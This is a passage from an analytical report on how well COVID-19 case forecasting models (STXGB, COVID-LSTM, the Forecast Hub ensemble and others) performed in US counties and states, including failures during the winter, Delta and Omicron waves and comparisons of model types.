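| 25 October to 29 November, and 10 to 24 January (nine dates) | 4.5% | 17.4% | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| 6 December to 3 January (five dates) | −18.1% | −13.3% | −8.6% | −1.1% |

Grouping the dates after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, but the pattern makes sense. The baseline, which forecasts no change, does badly during a long rise or fall, and it does worse at longer horizons. Near a peak, its forecast is reasonable, and a model that has learned to extend trends will overshoot.

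STXGB-FB's poor one-week average comes from a single date, 3 January 2021, when its error was 50% higher than the baseline's. Its average improvement on the baseline over the other 13 dates is zero. The target week for the 3 January forecast had the most reported cases of the pandemic up to then, and Vahedi and colleagues think health departments were catching up on cases from the New Year holiday.

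Their error maps also suggest a reporting problem. In early November, the model forecast too few cases across Georgia one week and too many the next. The cluster of errors almost exactly followed the state's border, which fits a delay in the state health department's reporting better than a change in the spread of infection. Vahedi and colleagues suggest that such short-term lags may explain why STXGB did so much better at longer horizons.

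### A spatial model for ten counties

In a much smaller test, a compartmental model beat the ensemble. Hatami, Chen and colleagues (2022) modelled the ten counties around Charlotte, North Carolina, in *Simulating and Forecasting the COVID-19 Spread in a U.S. Metropolitan Region*. In their model, the risk of exposure in one county depends partly on nearby counties. They fitted it to data up to 13 March 2021 and forecast the next four weeks.

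They used the root mean squared error (RMSE), which squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large misses count for more than in MAE. They pooled all four weeks into one figure per county, so their results can't show at which horizon the model did better. The table gives the figures for their three versions, which used different sets of background data.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Hub ensemble |
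|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average RMSE, ten counties | 87 | 87 | 134 | 169 |
| Average RMSE without Mecklenburg County | 62 | 61 | 112 | 89 |
| Counties in which it beat the ensemble | 7 | 6 | 3 | |

Hatami and colleagues write that their model beat the ensemble in eight counties, but they count whichever of its three versions did best in each county, which nobody could have known in advance. Much of the overall advantage also comes from Mecklenburg, the county that contains Charlotte, where the ensemble's RMSE was 882 and the three versions' were between 311 and 332. Without Mecklenburg, Model 3 does worse than the ensemble.

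Even in Mecklenburg, the new model, Model 1, got the direction of the trend wrong. Reported cases there rose from 1,328 in the first week to 1,724 in the fourth, while Model 1 forecast a fall from 1,677 to 1,241. Its error was 79 cases in the second week and 483 in the fourth. A pooled score doesn't show whether a model got the direction right, although that is probably what an official would most want to know from a four-week forecast.

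Hatami and colleagues repeated the test on four weeks in April and May 2021 and reported that the model again did well against the ensemble. The two tests together cover only eight weeks in one metropolitan area.

### The advantages of hindsight

The new models, unlike the Hub's, were designed after the outcome of the winter wave was known. Their training data excluded the test weeks, but hindsight can still help in other ways.

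One advantage of running a model later is access to corrected data. Suppose a county first reported 50 cases for a week and later revised the figure to 80. A Hub team forecasting at the time would have started from 50, while a model run months later would start from 80. Forecasting methods generally look more accurate with the final figures. Neither Lucas and colleagues nor Vahedi and colleagues mention using the counts as first reported, so both models probably had this advantage over the ensemble.

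This advantage may not explain the whole lead. The latest count should matter most for the one-week forecast, so corrected data should help most there, yet both models lost to the ensemble at that horizon. Rerunning the models on the counts available each week would settle the question. Lucas and colleagues have published their code and raw results, and Johns Hopkins kept a public record of changes to its data.

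Vahedi and colleagues compared five machine-learning methods and kept STXGB, which had the lowest error, but they used the same 14 weeks that they later used to compare it with the Hub's models. This would tend to make STXGB look more accurate than it is, though probably not by much, because the three tree-based methods had similar errors.

An LSTM network came last of the five, with an error about four times that of the best model. The error was measured on a log scale, and it means the network's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of more than three. Vahedi and colleagues attributed this to the small amount of training data, since neural networks need more data than decision trees. Yet COVID-LSTM, from the same research group and with a similar amount of data, later beat the ensemble by a wider margin than STXGB did. The first network did almost as badly on its training data as on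 the test weeks, so its training had probably failed. COVID-LSTM also used a longer history for each county and combined ten networks. The first network's poor result is therefore weak evidence against LSTMs in general.

### Two baselines that do not match

The size of the errors also differs between the two studies, which is harder to explain. STXGB-FB's average one-week MAE was 64.3 cases per county. It beat the baseline by at most 16% on any date, so the baseline's average in that study was at most about 76. The same baseline averaged 91 in the COVID-LSTM study.

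The COVID-LSTM test ran about three weeks longer. Errors in those extra weeks would have to average about 160 cases per county to raise the overall average from 76 over 14 weeks to 91 over 17. That is unlikely for February 2021, when cases were falling well below their peak. The studies may have used different versions of the case counts, or matched forecast dates to target weeks differently.

STXGB's lower figure (64, against 87 for COVID-LSTM) therefore doesn't show that it was the better one-week model. STXGB-FB was 4% worse than the baseline in its own study, while COVID-LSTM was 4% better than the baseline in its own. Even these percentages may not be fully comparable if the researchers scored the forecasts differently.

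### What the comparisons left out

Both studies compared the models with the ensemble by the error of their point forecasts, so the results don't show which model would have had the better weighted interval score (WIS).

COVID-LSTM and STXGB could both produce intervals, but neither group scored them county by county. Lucas and colleagues show COVID-LSTM's one-week intervals for six counties. Most outcomes fell inside, but six counties are too few to judge calibration. Vahedi and colleagues summed the lower and upper ends of STXGB's county intervals separately to make one national interval, which always contained the observed national total.

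That test is easier to pass than it sounds. Adding up the lower ends gives the total that would occur if every county had unusually few cases in the same week. Suppose 100 counties each expect 50 cases, with a 95% interval from 30 to 70. The summed interval is 3,000 to 7,000, but if the counties vary independently, the total will be between about 4,800 and 5,200 in 95% of weeks. Cases in real counties rise and fall together to some extent, so the right interval is wider than that, though still narrower than the sum. STXGB's intervals were also wider than the baseline's, which made them more likely to contain the outcome.

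The studies also left out a strong competitor. Lucas and colleagues describe COVID-LSTM as the first model to outperform the Hub ensemble over any horizon. To show that no earlier model had done so, they cite the Hub researchers' evaluation of death forecasts, which did not cover county-level cases. They cite the same evaluation to justify choosing UMass-MechBayes and the Google model as strong county models.

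LNQ-ens1 submitted case forecasts throughout the 17 test weeks and had a better relative WIS than the ensemble in the main evaluation. It may or may not have had a lower MAE at each horizon in those weeks, but the claim to be first can't be supported without that comparison. Vahedi and colleagues did not include LNQ-ens1 either. The data for the comparison are in the Hub's archive.

A health department would also have needed new input data every week. In April 2021, SafeGraph stopped publishing the data that STXGB-SG depends on, so nobody could have run that version in the same form during the Delta wave. It was the only version of STXGB that beat the ensemble at three weeks. The Facebook version did not have this problem at the time, but it beat the ensemble only at four weeks.

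### Later tests

Tests on the Delta and Omicron waves would be more informative than another test on the winter of 2020–21. Vaccination and faster-spreading variants changed how cases grew, so a model trained on 2020 data might have done much worse. Lucas and colleagues expected COVID-LSTM to adapt without a separate input for vaccination, because its effects would show up in the case counts, but their test ended before they could check this.

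*Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) describes an LSTM that forecasts hospital admissions and compares it with the Hub baseline and both Hub ensembles. Its results don't carry over directly to county cases because admissions forecasters can draw on recent case reports.

*Machine Learning and Probabilistic Approaches for Forecasting COVID-19 Transmission and Cases* does forecast cases, but it compares its machine-learning ensemble with EpiNow2, a software package that estimates how fast an infection is spreading and projects cases from that. At seven days, the ensemble's median percentage agreement with the reported counts was 85.7%, against 83.8% for EpiNow2. At 21 days, the figures were 81.0% and 67.6%, and in a second scenario they were 74.8% and 66.2%. As in the Colorado studies, the machine-learning ensemble's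 advantage was larger at the longer horizon, but beating EpiNow2 doesn't show that it would have beaten the Hub ensemble.

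## When did the forecasts fail?

The forecasts were least reliable when case counts were changing quickly. Lopez and colleagues found that the 95% prediction intervals contained fewer than half of the reported case counts while the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing. If the errors followed a bell curve, intervals that contained only half of the outcomes would need to be almost three times as wide to contain 95%.

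Lopez and colleagues plotted average WIS and 95% coverage week by week for the nation, the states and the largest counties. They describe the three sets of plots together and give no separate numbers for counties. At all three scales, the Hub ensemble beat the baseline more often than not, and forecasts generally got worse as cases rose. Their closer analyses of epidemic phases, forecast direction and reporting errors cover only states.

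### Three waves

In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the Hub ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the case counts for states and territories, even one week ahead. In January 2021, the forecasts erred in the opposite direction, missing the start of a steep fall in cases. By early March, most of the Hub's forecasters expected cases to keep falling, from about 477,000 in the week ending 1 March to between 350,000 and 450,000 a week over the next four weeks, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Forecasters Predict COVID-19 Case Counts Will Keep Falling* (2021).

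Every model had a low WIS in June 2021 because there were few cases. Coverage fell again that summer as Delta spread.

The forecasts did worst in the early Omicron wave. In mid-December 2021, the CDC expected about 620,000 to 1.3 million new cases by Christmas, according to WHEC's *CDC predicts up to 1.3 million new COVID cases by Christmas*. A question on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, about when the seven-day average would next pass 200,000 cases a day, closed on 26 December. That rate is about 1.4 million cases a week, just above the CDC's range, though the two figures may come from different data.

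The last ensemble the CDC posted did even worse, with the highest WIS of the whole period at every scale. In most places, the reported count fell outside its 95% interval at every horizon. The very high case counts explain part of the record WIS, but not the missed intervals. The CDC's last file of state and county forecasts is dated Monday 20 December, so by the Hub's calendar its one-week forecasts were for a week that had already begun.

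### How a good average hides bad weeks

Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), a group that included the Hub's leaders, examined the ensemble's state forecasts in *On the predictability of COVID-19*. One week ahead, the 95% intervals contained 89% to 92% of outcomes for cases, hospitalizations and deaths. Coverage for cases was below 80% at three and four weeks, while coverage for deaths was still 88% at four weeks.

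Average coverage of about 90% at one week ahead is compatible with the collapse in November 2020. If the intervals contain 95% of outcomes in nine weeks out of ten and 45% in the tenth, the average is 90%. Over the roughly 60 weeks of case forecasts the Hub had collected, that would be six bad weeks. An official who looked only at the average would have thought the forecasts slightly overconfident, even though more than half of outcomes in those six weeks would have fallen outside the intervals.

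Judging forecasters only by the weeks when cases surged can also be too harsh, because it favours a forecaster who always predicts a surge. This problem is known as the forecaster's dilemma. Misses also tend to cluster because waves hit many states at once, so Reich and colleagues don't treat one week of low coverage as a failure. They concluded that the miscalibration was systematic because the intervals failed for several weeks in a row in more than one wave. The figure of under 80% at the longer horizons supports this conclusion, since it includes the quiet weeks too.

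### Sorting weeks by phase

Lopez and colleagues also tested whether forecasts did worse in particular parts of a wave. They gave each week in each state one of four labels, based on published estimates of the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects at that time. An epidemic grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

They labelled a week "increasing" if the number had a 90% probability of being above 1, and "decreasing" if it had a 90% probability of being below 1. Many weeks met neither condition, so they labelled those based on the weeks around them. Weeks between two increasing stretches were also labelled increasing, and weeks between two decreasing stretches were labelled decreasing. Weeks between an increase and a decrease were labelled the "peak", and weeks between a decrease and an increase were labelled the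 "nadir", or low point.

Suppose a state's weekly estimates were growing, unclear, growing, unclear, unclear, shrinking, unclear and growing. The labels would be increasing for the first three weeks, peak for the next two, then decreasing, nadir and increasing. The label for an unclear week depends partly on later weeks, so an official in the fourth week could not have known that the state was at its peak.

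Lopez and colleagues then used these labels in one regression per model, which compares scores as if case numbers were the same in every phase:

log(WIS) = constant + phase effect + horizon effect + curve for log(reported cases) + error

Most models did worst in the increasing phase, next worst in the decreasing phase, and better at peaks and nadirs. Nearly all had their best 95% coverage in nadirs. Only LNQ-ens1 and the Hub ensemble beat the baseline in all four phases, but LNQ-ens1's record ends before Delta.

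Lopez and colleagues compared each model's WIS in a given phase with the baseline's average over all phases. If the baseline scored 140 in increasing weeks, 60 at peaks and 100 on average, a model that scored 120 in increasing weeks would have a ratio of 1.2, which looks like a loss even though the model beat the baseline in those weeks. A model that scored 80 at peaks would have a ratio of 0.8 even though it lost to the baseline there. Lopez and colleagues say that the baseline did relatively well at peaks, so beating its average there was easier than beating the baseline itself. The results for LNQ-ens1 and the ensemble are more impressive in the increasing phase, where the baseline's average was harder to beat.

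The state labels also don't apply directly to counties, because each state has only one label, even when a wave is receding in its cities and still growing in its rural counties. The evaluation has no equivalent regression for counties.

### Forecasts of an increase came late

Lopez and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts got the direction of change right. They compared each forecast's 50% interval with the last known count. If the whole interval was above that count, they classed it as a forecast of an increase, and if the whole interval was below, as a forecast of a decrease. They classed all other forecasts as "stable or uncertain". A quarter of a forecast's probability lies below its 50% interval, so a forecast of an increase meant that the team saw at least a 75% chance of one. The invented forecast for Autauga County, with a 50% interval of 42 to 71, would be classed as an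 increase if the last count was 40, as stable or uncertain if it was 50, and as a decrease if it was 80.

Most forecasts predicted stable cases or were uncertain. Forecasts of an increase were most common for weeks at the peak, followed by weeks in the increasing phase. Forecasts of a decrease were common in the decreasing phase and at low points, and some teams often predicted decreases while cases were rising.

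Lopez and colleagues interpret the first result to mean that models predicted continued growth when cases were about to level off. That is probably true of many of the forecasts, but some may have had the direction right. For example, suppose a place reports 70, 100, 150, 225, 300, 300, 225, 150 and 100 cases over nine weeks. A forecaster predicts two weeks ahead by adding the latest weekly change to the latest weekly count, which assumes that growth will continue at about half its recent pace.

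| Week being forecast | Last known count | Forecast | Reported | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (increasing) | 100 | 130 | 225 | 95 too low |
| 5 (peak) | 150 | 200 | 300 | 100 too low |
| 6 (peak) | 225 | 300 | 300 | none |
| 7 (decreasing) | 300 | 375 | 225 | 150 too high |
| 8 (decreasing) | 300 | 300 | 150 | 150 too high |
| 9 (decreasing) | 225 | 150 | 100 | 50 too high |

Both forecasts for the peak weeks correctly predict an increase, because the forecaster made them while cases were still rising, but one is far too low. That low forecast fits another finding by Lopez and colleagues, that most teams underpredicted both at peaks and while cases were rising.

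The forecasts gave poor warning of increases. Only a minority of the forecasts for increasing weeks confidently predicted the direction, so an official who waited for the models to predict a rise would often have waited until the wave was well under way.

### Why the models missed the turns

In the example, the same rule gives forecasts that are too low while cases are rising and too high while they are falling. The Hub's models had the same pattern during the large waves, when the ensemble and other teams' models often predicted that cases would rise or fall more slowly than they did.

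Some of this is unavoidable, because sorting weeks by whether cases rose or fell makes even a well-calibrated forecast look biased. Suppose cases are at 100 and are equally likely to rise to 150 or fall to 70. A median forecast of 100 will be too low whenever cases rise and too high whenever they fall. But a well-calibrated forecaster would submit intervals wide enough to include both outcomes. Most of the Hub's models submitted intervals that were too narrow, especially when cases were rising or falling rapidly.

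Combining the models only partly corrected this. The Hub took the median at each quantile level, which produces an interval of roughly typical width even when the models disagree. If three models early in a wave give 95% intervals of 80 to 120, 130 to 190 and 200 to 300, the median of the lower ends is 130 and the median of the upper ends is 190. The combined interval is then just the middle model's, and doesn't reflect how much the other two forecasts differ from it. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022), which studied state forecasts up to March 2022, found that the widths of the ensemble's 95% intervals tended to rank near the middle of the teams' own.

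A few models did predict a rise early. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm, a model by the physicist Dean Karlen, was the only one in the Hub to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best relative WIS by a wide margin. It then predicted continued growth as the wave began to recede, and within a few weeks its relative WIS was the worst. In January 2022, JHUAPL-Bucky was similarly one of a few models to predict the rise of Omicron, but it overshot near the peak.

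These reversals were a particular problem for ensembles that weighted models by their recent scores. A model needed several weeks of good results to receive a large weight, and by then the wave was turning and the model was about to fail. Ray and colleagues found that weighting increased the ensemble's overshooting at peaks for cases but reduced it for deaths.

Forecasters had no good early signal for when to switch. Reich and colleagues report that digital data improved case forecasts most when cases were stable, and that the improvements often disappeared when cases rose rapidly.

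*Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts* describes a similar problem with forecasts of how many COVID-19 patients were in hospital in each California county. For forecasts two weeks ahead, COVID NearTerm, a statistical model, had the best typical rank during the Alpha and Delta periods, and LEMMA, a compartmental model, had the best during Omicron. Errors also varied more during Omicron. Most forecasts were too low, but a few were far too high.

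### Reporting errors do not explain the failures

Health departments delayed, corrected and sometimes released case reports in batches, so the models might have scored poorly because the counts were unreliable. Lopez and colleagues tested this by removing suspect weeks from the state data and rerunning the phase regressions.

First they removed the weeks that health departments had later revised, about one in six. Revisions affected 43 of the 51 jurisdictions. Then they looked for outliers with three algorithms, each of which compared a day's count with the pattern in a 21-day window. One used a rolling median, and the other two separated the trend from the rest of the series, one with a repeating seasonal pattern and one without. If at least two of the three flagged a count as an outlier, they removed that week and the week after. Neither check changed the results in any important way.

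The second check probably removed much more data than the article suggests. The article describes the outliers as 686 of 27,489 combinations of week and location, or about 3%. But 51 jurisdictions over the 77 weeks of the phase analysis make only 3,927 such combinations, and 27,489 is exactly seven times that number, so the figures almost certainly count days. Up to 17% of the combinations could therefore have contained an outlier. The check is more convincing as a result, because the findings held up after a larger cut.

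Ray and colleagues warn that the ranking of individual models may still shift dramatically depending on whether evaluators use the counts as first reported or as later corrected. For example, Ohio's death data for 15 February 2021 contained a large spike, which was spread over earlier dates within a week. The axis on the paper's chart of one model's forecast from that day runs to 2.5 million deaths a week, in a state of fewer than 12 million people. The plain median protected the ensemble from forecasts like that one. Ray and colleagues also found that reporting anomalies made little difference to how the ensembles compared with one another.

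### How the Hub and the CDC responded

After a preliminary evaluation in late August 2021, the Hub cut its official case ensemble forecast from four weeks ahead to two on 6 September. COVID-19 Forecast Hub's *2021 09 14 weekly report* (2021) attributes the cut to "persistent large inaccuracies" at the longer horizons. The two-week forecast still had a wide national range, about 570,000 to 1.31 million cases for the week ending 25 September. By the end of September, the Hub had cut the official forecast to one week.

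Reich and colleagues say they set no criteria in advance. After looking at the results, they settled on an informal rule that a forecast was reliable enough to publish if the coverage of its 95% intervals never stayed below 50% for more than three weeks in a row. The rule is lenient, since a forecast could miss most outcomes for three weeks and still pass, but virtually all of the forecasts the Hub suspended had failed it.

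Very wide intervals can pass a coverage test, so the ensemble's WIS was also compared with the baseline's. On average, the ensemble was better at every horizon. Its lead grew from 33% at one week to 47% at four weeks for deaths, but shrank for cases. In the county comparisons from the winter of 2020–21, the ensemble's lead was about the same at every horizon, but those comparisons used only point forecasts and ended before Delta. During Delta, the ensemble's longer-range case forecasts were worse than the baseline's in multiple weeks.

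The published evidence for the cut came from state forecasts, although the Hub's official ensemble also covered counties. The Hub kept producing four-week forecasts for research and stored them separately, so Lopez and colleagues could score them up to December.

Reich and colleagues wanted evidence from both the rise and the fall of another wave before restoring the longer forecasts, because three- and four-week forecasts could look accurate for many months and then fail for a sustained period. The one-week limit was still in force in January 2023, as COVID-19 Forecast Hub's *2023 01 12 weekly report* (2023) shows.

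The CDC used its own criteria, which changed over time, to decide which case forecasts to post. In some weeks it might post only the one-week forecasts and in others all four horizons, with a strong disclaimer. After the failures of December 2021 it stopped posting any. It said on its website in January 2022 that more reported cases than expected had fallen outside the prediction intervals at all four horizons. It would keep collecting and analysing case forecasts, but would not summarise them "until sustained improvements in performance are observed". It also warned against relying on the ensembles to predict whether or when trends would change rapidly.

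(CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* dates the end of the case forecasts to February 2022, but the January notice shows that the agency had already stopped presenting them by then.)

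## What kind of method worked best?

No single type of model performed best. In the main evaluation, six models beat the Hub baseline for both state and national forecasts: two ensembles, a neural network, a statistical model of growth and two models of how infection spreads through a population. Combining forecasts improved accuracy most reliably, but nobody has established why the most accurate combination, LNQ-ens1, did so well.

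### Models of how infection spreads

CU-select, JHUAPL-Bucky and part of UVA-Ensemble calculate how infection moves within and between counties. Adiga, Dubhashi and colleagues (2020), in *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*, explain the general design. The model sorts each county's residents into people who are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and recovered, which gives it the name SEIR. Travel links the counties. In simplified form, the daily number of new infections in a county is:

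new infections = β × S × m

Here β is the transmission rate, S is the number of susceptible residents, and m is the share of people who are infectious in the places where those residents spend their time.

Suppose a county has 40,000 susceptible residents. They spend 80% of their time in the county, where 0.5% of people are infectious, and 20% in a nearby city, where 2% are. Then m is 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.008. If β is 0.3, the model gives 0.3 × 40,000 × 0.008 = 96 new infections a day, compared with 60 if nobody travelled to the city. The model then moves people from one group to the next and recalculates m for every county, repeating this for each day of the forecast.

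The model also needs a reporting rate, because the Hub asked for reported cases. If the county records a third of its infections, 96 infections a day become 32 reported cases a day, or 224 a week. Both β and the reporting rate changed during the pandemic, and an error in either directly affects the forecast.

CU-select came from Jeffrey Shaman's group at Columbia University. *Fast and Accurate Forecasting of COVID-19 Deaths Using the SIkJα Model* (2020), which introduces a rival model from the University of Southern California, describes Columbia's as a county-level SEIR model with different contact rates between counties. Of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated at any scale, only CU-select, COVIDAnalytics-DELPHI and UCLA-SuEIR assumed that distancing and similar habits would change during the forecast period. Of these three, only CU-select beat the baseline for both the states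 and the nation, so this assumption was not enough by itself.

JHUAPL-Bucky, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, is a spatial compartmental model that uses public mobility data, according to *MSGNN* (2023), a paper on a neural network for epidemic forecasting. Bucky was one of the few models to predict the rise of Omicron, but it overshot near the peak. A compartmental model can do both because it keeps applying the transmission rate estimated during the rise until few susceptible people remain or the team changes the rate.

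UVA-Ensemble drew on PatchSim, the University of Virginia's county model. PatchSim uses commuting and airline data to estimate how much of each day the residents of one county spend in another. The team ran it under various scenarios and kept those with the best past performance. Adiga and colleagues report that by the summer of 2020 the team was combining PatchSim's output with an autoregressive model, which predicts new values from past ones, and an LSTM, the type of neural network used in COVID-LSTM.

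### Models that learn from past counts

LANL-GrowthRate came from Los Alamos National Laboratory. *COFFEE* (Castro, Fairchild and colleagues, 2021) documents the laboratory's method for forecasting daily cases and deaths. One part of the model describes how the number of infections changes over time, and another converts infections into reported cases. The model then calculates deaths as a fraction of new cases.

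COFFEE, the model behind the LANL-GrowthRate forecasts, fits each place independently. This makes it fast, because a computer can fit thousands of counties at the same time. But a county with five cases a week provides very little information about its own growth rate, and the model can't use data from similar counties. That may be why LANL-GrowthRate beat the baseline for states and the nation but did worse than the baseline in smaller counties.

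Microsoft-DeepSTIA is a deep spatio-temporal network, a neural network with many layers that learns patterns across places and over time. FAIR-NRAR, from Facebook's AI lab, is a recurrent neural network, which processes a series one step at a time. According to Lucas and colleagues, its inputs are past cases and deaths, people's movements, each region's social and demographic make-up, and local policies.

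Lucas and colleagues chose FAIR-NRAR for comparison because its structure was the most similar to that of their own model, COVID-LSTM. In their test, FAIR-NRAR's four-week error was 60% higher than COVID-LSTM's and almost the same as the baseline's. COVID-LSTM had the advantage of hindsight, but such a large gap between two similar networks suggests that a model's type is a poor guide to its accuracy.

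LNQ-ens1 is harder to classify. Abrar and colleagues credit it to Wolfinger and Lander, who posted it as LockNQuay on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. The team wrote that its three machine-learning models also used "other embedded models and datasets", so LNQ-ens1 may have contained more than three models.

The team also reset the weights by hand each week, so the forecasts depended partly on the judgment of whoever chose them. Suppose the three models forecast 50, 60 and 90 cases for a county and the team combined them as a weighted average. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would give 61 cases. If the third model had done best the week before and the team reversed the weights, the result would be 73.

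### Ensembles compared with single models

The 26 models in the main evaluation included four ensembles, two naive models and 20 single models. Two of the ensembles beat the baseline for both the states and the nation, compared with four of the 20 single models, some of which may not have forecast at both scales. This favours ensembles, but four is a small sample, and UVA-Ensemble and the Hub's trained ensemble did not beat the baseline at both scales.

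Combining models works because some of their errors cancel. Suppose ten models each have errors with a standard deviation of 20 cases, which is a variance of 400. Half of that variance, 200, comes from mistakes all the models share, such as failing to foresee a holiday backlog. The other 200 comes from mistakes specific to each model.

If the errors follow a bell curve, taking the median of the ten forecasts cuts the individual part to about 28 and leaves the shared 200 unchanged. The typical miss falls from 20 cases to about 15. With 30 models it would be 14.5, and adding more could never bring it below 14.1. Cramer and colleagues report that the median number of teams' main models contributing case forecasts each week was 30, and that fewer covered counties. But this example suggests that the first ten models provide most of the benefit.

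The same cancellation makes the prediction intervals more reliable. Lopez and colleagues attribute part of the Hub ensemble's success to combining uncertainty across models, and they cite earlier studies in which ensembles had wider intervals than their members. But the Hub took the median at each quantile level, which tends to give an interval about as wide as a typical member's, so wider intervals are probably not the main reason.

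A more accurate centre can raise an interval's coverage without widening it. In the example, suppose each model's 95% interval extends 25 cases either side of its median. If a model typically misses by 20 cases, its interval would contain about 79% of outcomes. The combined interval is just as wide, but it would contain about 90% because its centre typically misses by only 15 cases. It would still be overconfident, as the Hub ensemble was, but less so than the individual models' intervals.

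Combining forecasts helps less when the models' shared error grows, as when they all underestimate a surge. Averaging the teams' probabilities instead of taking medians of their quantiles would have widened the intervals whenever the teams disagreed, but it would have helped less when they agreed and were all wrong.

### Why weights added so little

The Hub's trained ensemble, which gave more weight to models with good recent scores, did no better than the plain median.

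Suppose two models have independent errors, and one typically misses by 10 cases and the other by 12. The table shows the typical miss of a weighted average of their forecasts.

| Weights (better model, worse model) | Typical miss |
|---|---|
| Equal (0.50, 0.50) | 7.8 |
| Ideal (0.59, 0.41) | 7.7 |
| Reversed (0.41, 0.59) | 8.2 |

The ideal weights improve on equal weights by less than 2%, and reversing them makes the forecast about 5% worse. Unequal weights are therefore worthwhile only if the Hub can reliably identify the better model or if the models differ greatly.

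It was hard to identify the better models reliably. The trained ensemble relied on models' scores from the previous twelve weeks, and since waves hit most of the country together, thousands of county scores from those weeks might reflect a single rise or fall. Scores at longer horizons were also out of date. The most recent four-week forecast that the Hub could score was already about four weeks old, and the epidemic might have turned since it was made.

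The trained ensemble may also have had few models to choose from in some counties. It used the ten best, but the CDC's chart for Autauga County showed only seven named models besides the ensemble. In counties with so few models, picking the top ten would have excluded almost none.

LNQ-ens1 weighted its models by their performance over an even shorter period, the previous week, and still did best, but its advantage may not have come from the weights.

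### What the audit found about model types

Abrar and colleagues give the most direct county-level comparison of model types. They read the papers behind the 36 models in their audit and sorted the models by hand into five types. Their regression compared the types, with compartmental models as the reference. As in the audit's other results, the multipliers apply to the square root of the loss per resident, so the last column shows them squared.

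| Type of model | Multiplier on the square root of the loss | Approximate multiplier on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Compartmental | 1 | 1 |
| Ensemble | 1.007 | 1.01 |
| Deep learning | 1.037 | 1.08 |
| Statistical | 1.076 | 1.16 |
| Baseline | 1.121 | 1.26 |

The table's 1.007 for ensembles suggests that they were no better than compartmental models, but it applies in full only to ensembles that teams built themselves. The regression also gives every model a multiplier for mobility data, depending on whether it is classed as using none, using some, or "mixed". Abrar and colleagues reserved the mixed category, which has a multiplier of 0.864, for the Hub's own ensembles because these combine models with and without mobility data.

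The two multipliers for the Hub's ensembles combine to 1.007 × 0.864 = 0.87, so their loss was roughly 24% lower than that of compartmental models without mobility data. The 0.864 measures the difference between the Hub's ensembles and the teams' ensembles, not an effect of mixing in mobility data, because only the Hub's ensembles belong to that category.

The figure of 0.87 also mostly reflects one simple method, the median. Four of the audit's models were presumably Hub ensembles. Cramer and colleagues explain that one of these, COVIDhub_CDC-ensemble, took its case forecasts directly from the plain four-week median, and the Hub's official ensemble used the same kind of median for cases.

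In the audit, baselines had the highest loss of the five model types, but in the main evaluation the baseline beat most teams' models for states and probably for counties too. The two studies scored forecasts differently. The main evaluation used relative WIS, which depends heavily on populous counties and large surges, and the audit's method gave both much less weight. A model that was slightly better than the baseline in most weeks and much worse in a few would look good in the audit and poor in the main evaluation. The audit also covered more models and a longer period, so the scoring may not explain all of the difference.

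Some models also don't fit neatly into one of the five types. Adiga and colleagues describe the Los Alamos model as a hybrid of statistical and epidemiological methods, but the audit has no hybrid type. Abrar and colleagues cite the model from Google and Harvard as an example of deep learning, while Lucas and colleagues describe it as an SEIR model that uses machine learning to set the rates at which people move between groups. Reclassifying a few such models could easily change multipliers as close together as 1.04 and 1.08.

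### Gaps between communities, by type of model

Abrar and colleagues also examined whether some types of model had more equal errors across counties. The table compares micropolitan and rural counties with large metropolitan ones, and a county where every resident is Hispanic with one that has no Hispanic residents. The second comparison again assumes that the regression used proportions. The figures are on the square-root scale.

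| Type of model | Micropolitan and rural | Hispanic share |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | +4.4% | +19.3% |
| Baseline | +4.9% | +28.1% |
| Ensemble | +5.3% | +18.3% |
| Compartmental | +6.6% | +23.5% |
| Statistical | +9.7% | +21.3% |

Abrar and colleagues conclude that deep learning performed most evenly across levels of urbanisation. They suggest that it captures patterns across places and time without the behavioural assumptions of other models. Another possible reason is that many neural networks learn from all counties at once, while some statistical models, like the one from Los Alamos, learn from each county separately and have little data to learn from in rural areas.

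However, a model with a small gap between rural and metropolitan counties isn't necessarily accurate. The baseline has the second-smallest gap in the table but the highest loss overall.

### Did mobility data help?

Models that used mobility data had almost the same errors as models that did not. Their loss was about 0.4% lower (a multiplier of 0.996 in the regression). The difference was statistically significant but too small to matter in practice to a county official.

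Models with mobility data had smaller gaps between communities. The gap between rural and large metropolitan counties was 5.8%, compared with 8.8% for models without mobility data, and the gap for Hispanic share was 18.5%, compared with 31.2%. Abrar and colleagues see this as a reason for modellers to use mobility data.

But if the average error stayed the same while the gap narrowed, errors must have risen in some counties. Roughly two thirds of counties are micropolitan or rural, so the published multipliers imply that models with mobility data had errors about 2% higher in large metropolitan counties and less than 1% lower in micropolitan and rural ones. The gap therefore narrowed mainly because forecasts for large metropolitan counties were worse.

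Adiga and colleagues suggest why travel data might add little by this stage. Models that link places by travel are most useful early in an outbreak, when people carry the virus to new areas. Once the virus is everywhere, local behaviour matters more, and data on travel between counties capture little of that. The Hub began collecting case forecasts in July 2020, after the virus had spread across the country.

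The audit compares different teams, though, and those that used mobility data may have differed from the rest in many other ways. Removing the data from a single model is a better test. When Vahedi and colleagues removed both mobility data and information on connections between counties from STXGB, its one-week error rose by about 8%.

*Examining COVID-19 Forecasting using Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2020) reports similar tests on three other models. It measures error on a log scale, so the results reflect relative errors.

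| Model | Error without mobility data | Error with mobility data |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA (a statistical time-series model) | 0.0124 | 0.0144 |
| LSTM | 0.0125 | 0.0121 |
| Seq2Seq (a network that turns one series into another) | 0.0118 | 0.0116 |

Mobility data lowered the error by 3% for the LSTM and 2% for Seq2Seq, and raised it by 16% for ARIMA. Seq2Seq did 2% worse with the data when scored on the change in cases instead of the number of cases. The paper dates from July 2020, so the tests used only the first months of the pandemic, when travel should have mattered most. The value of the data seems to depend on the model, which an average across 36 models would not show.

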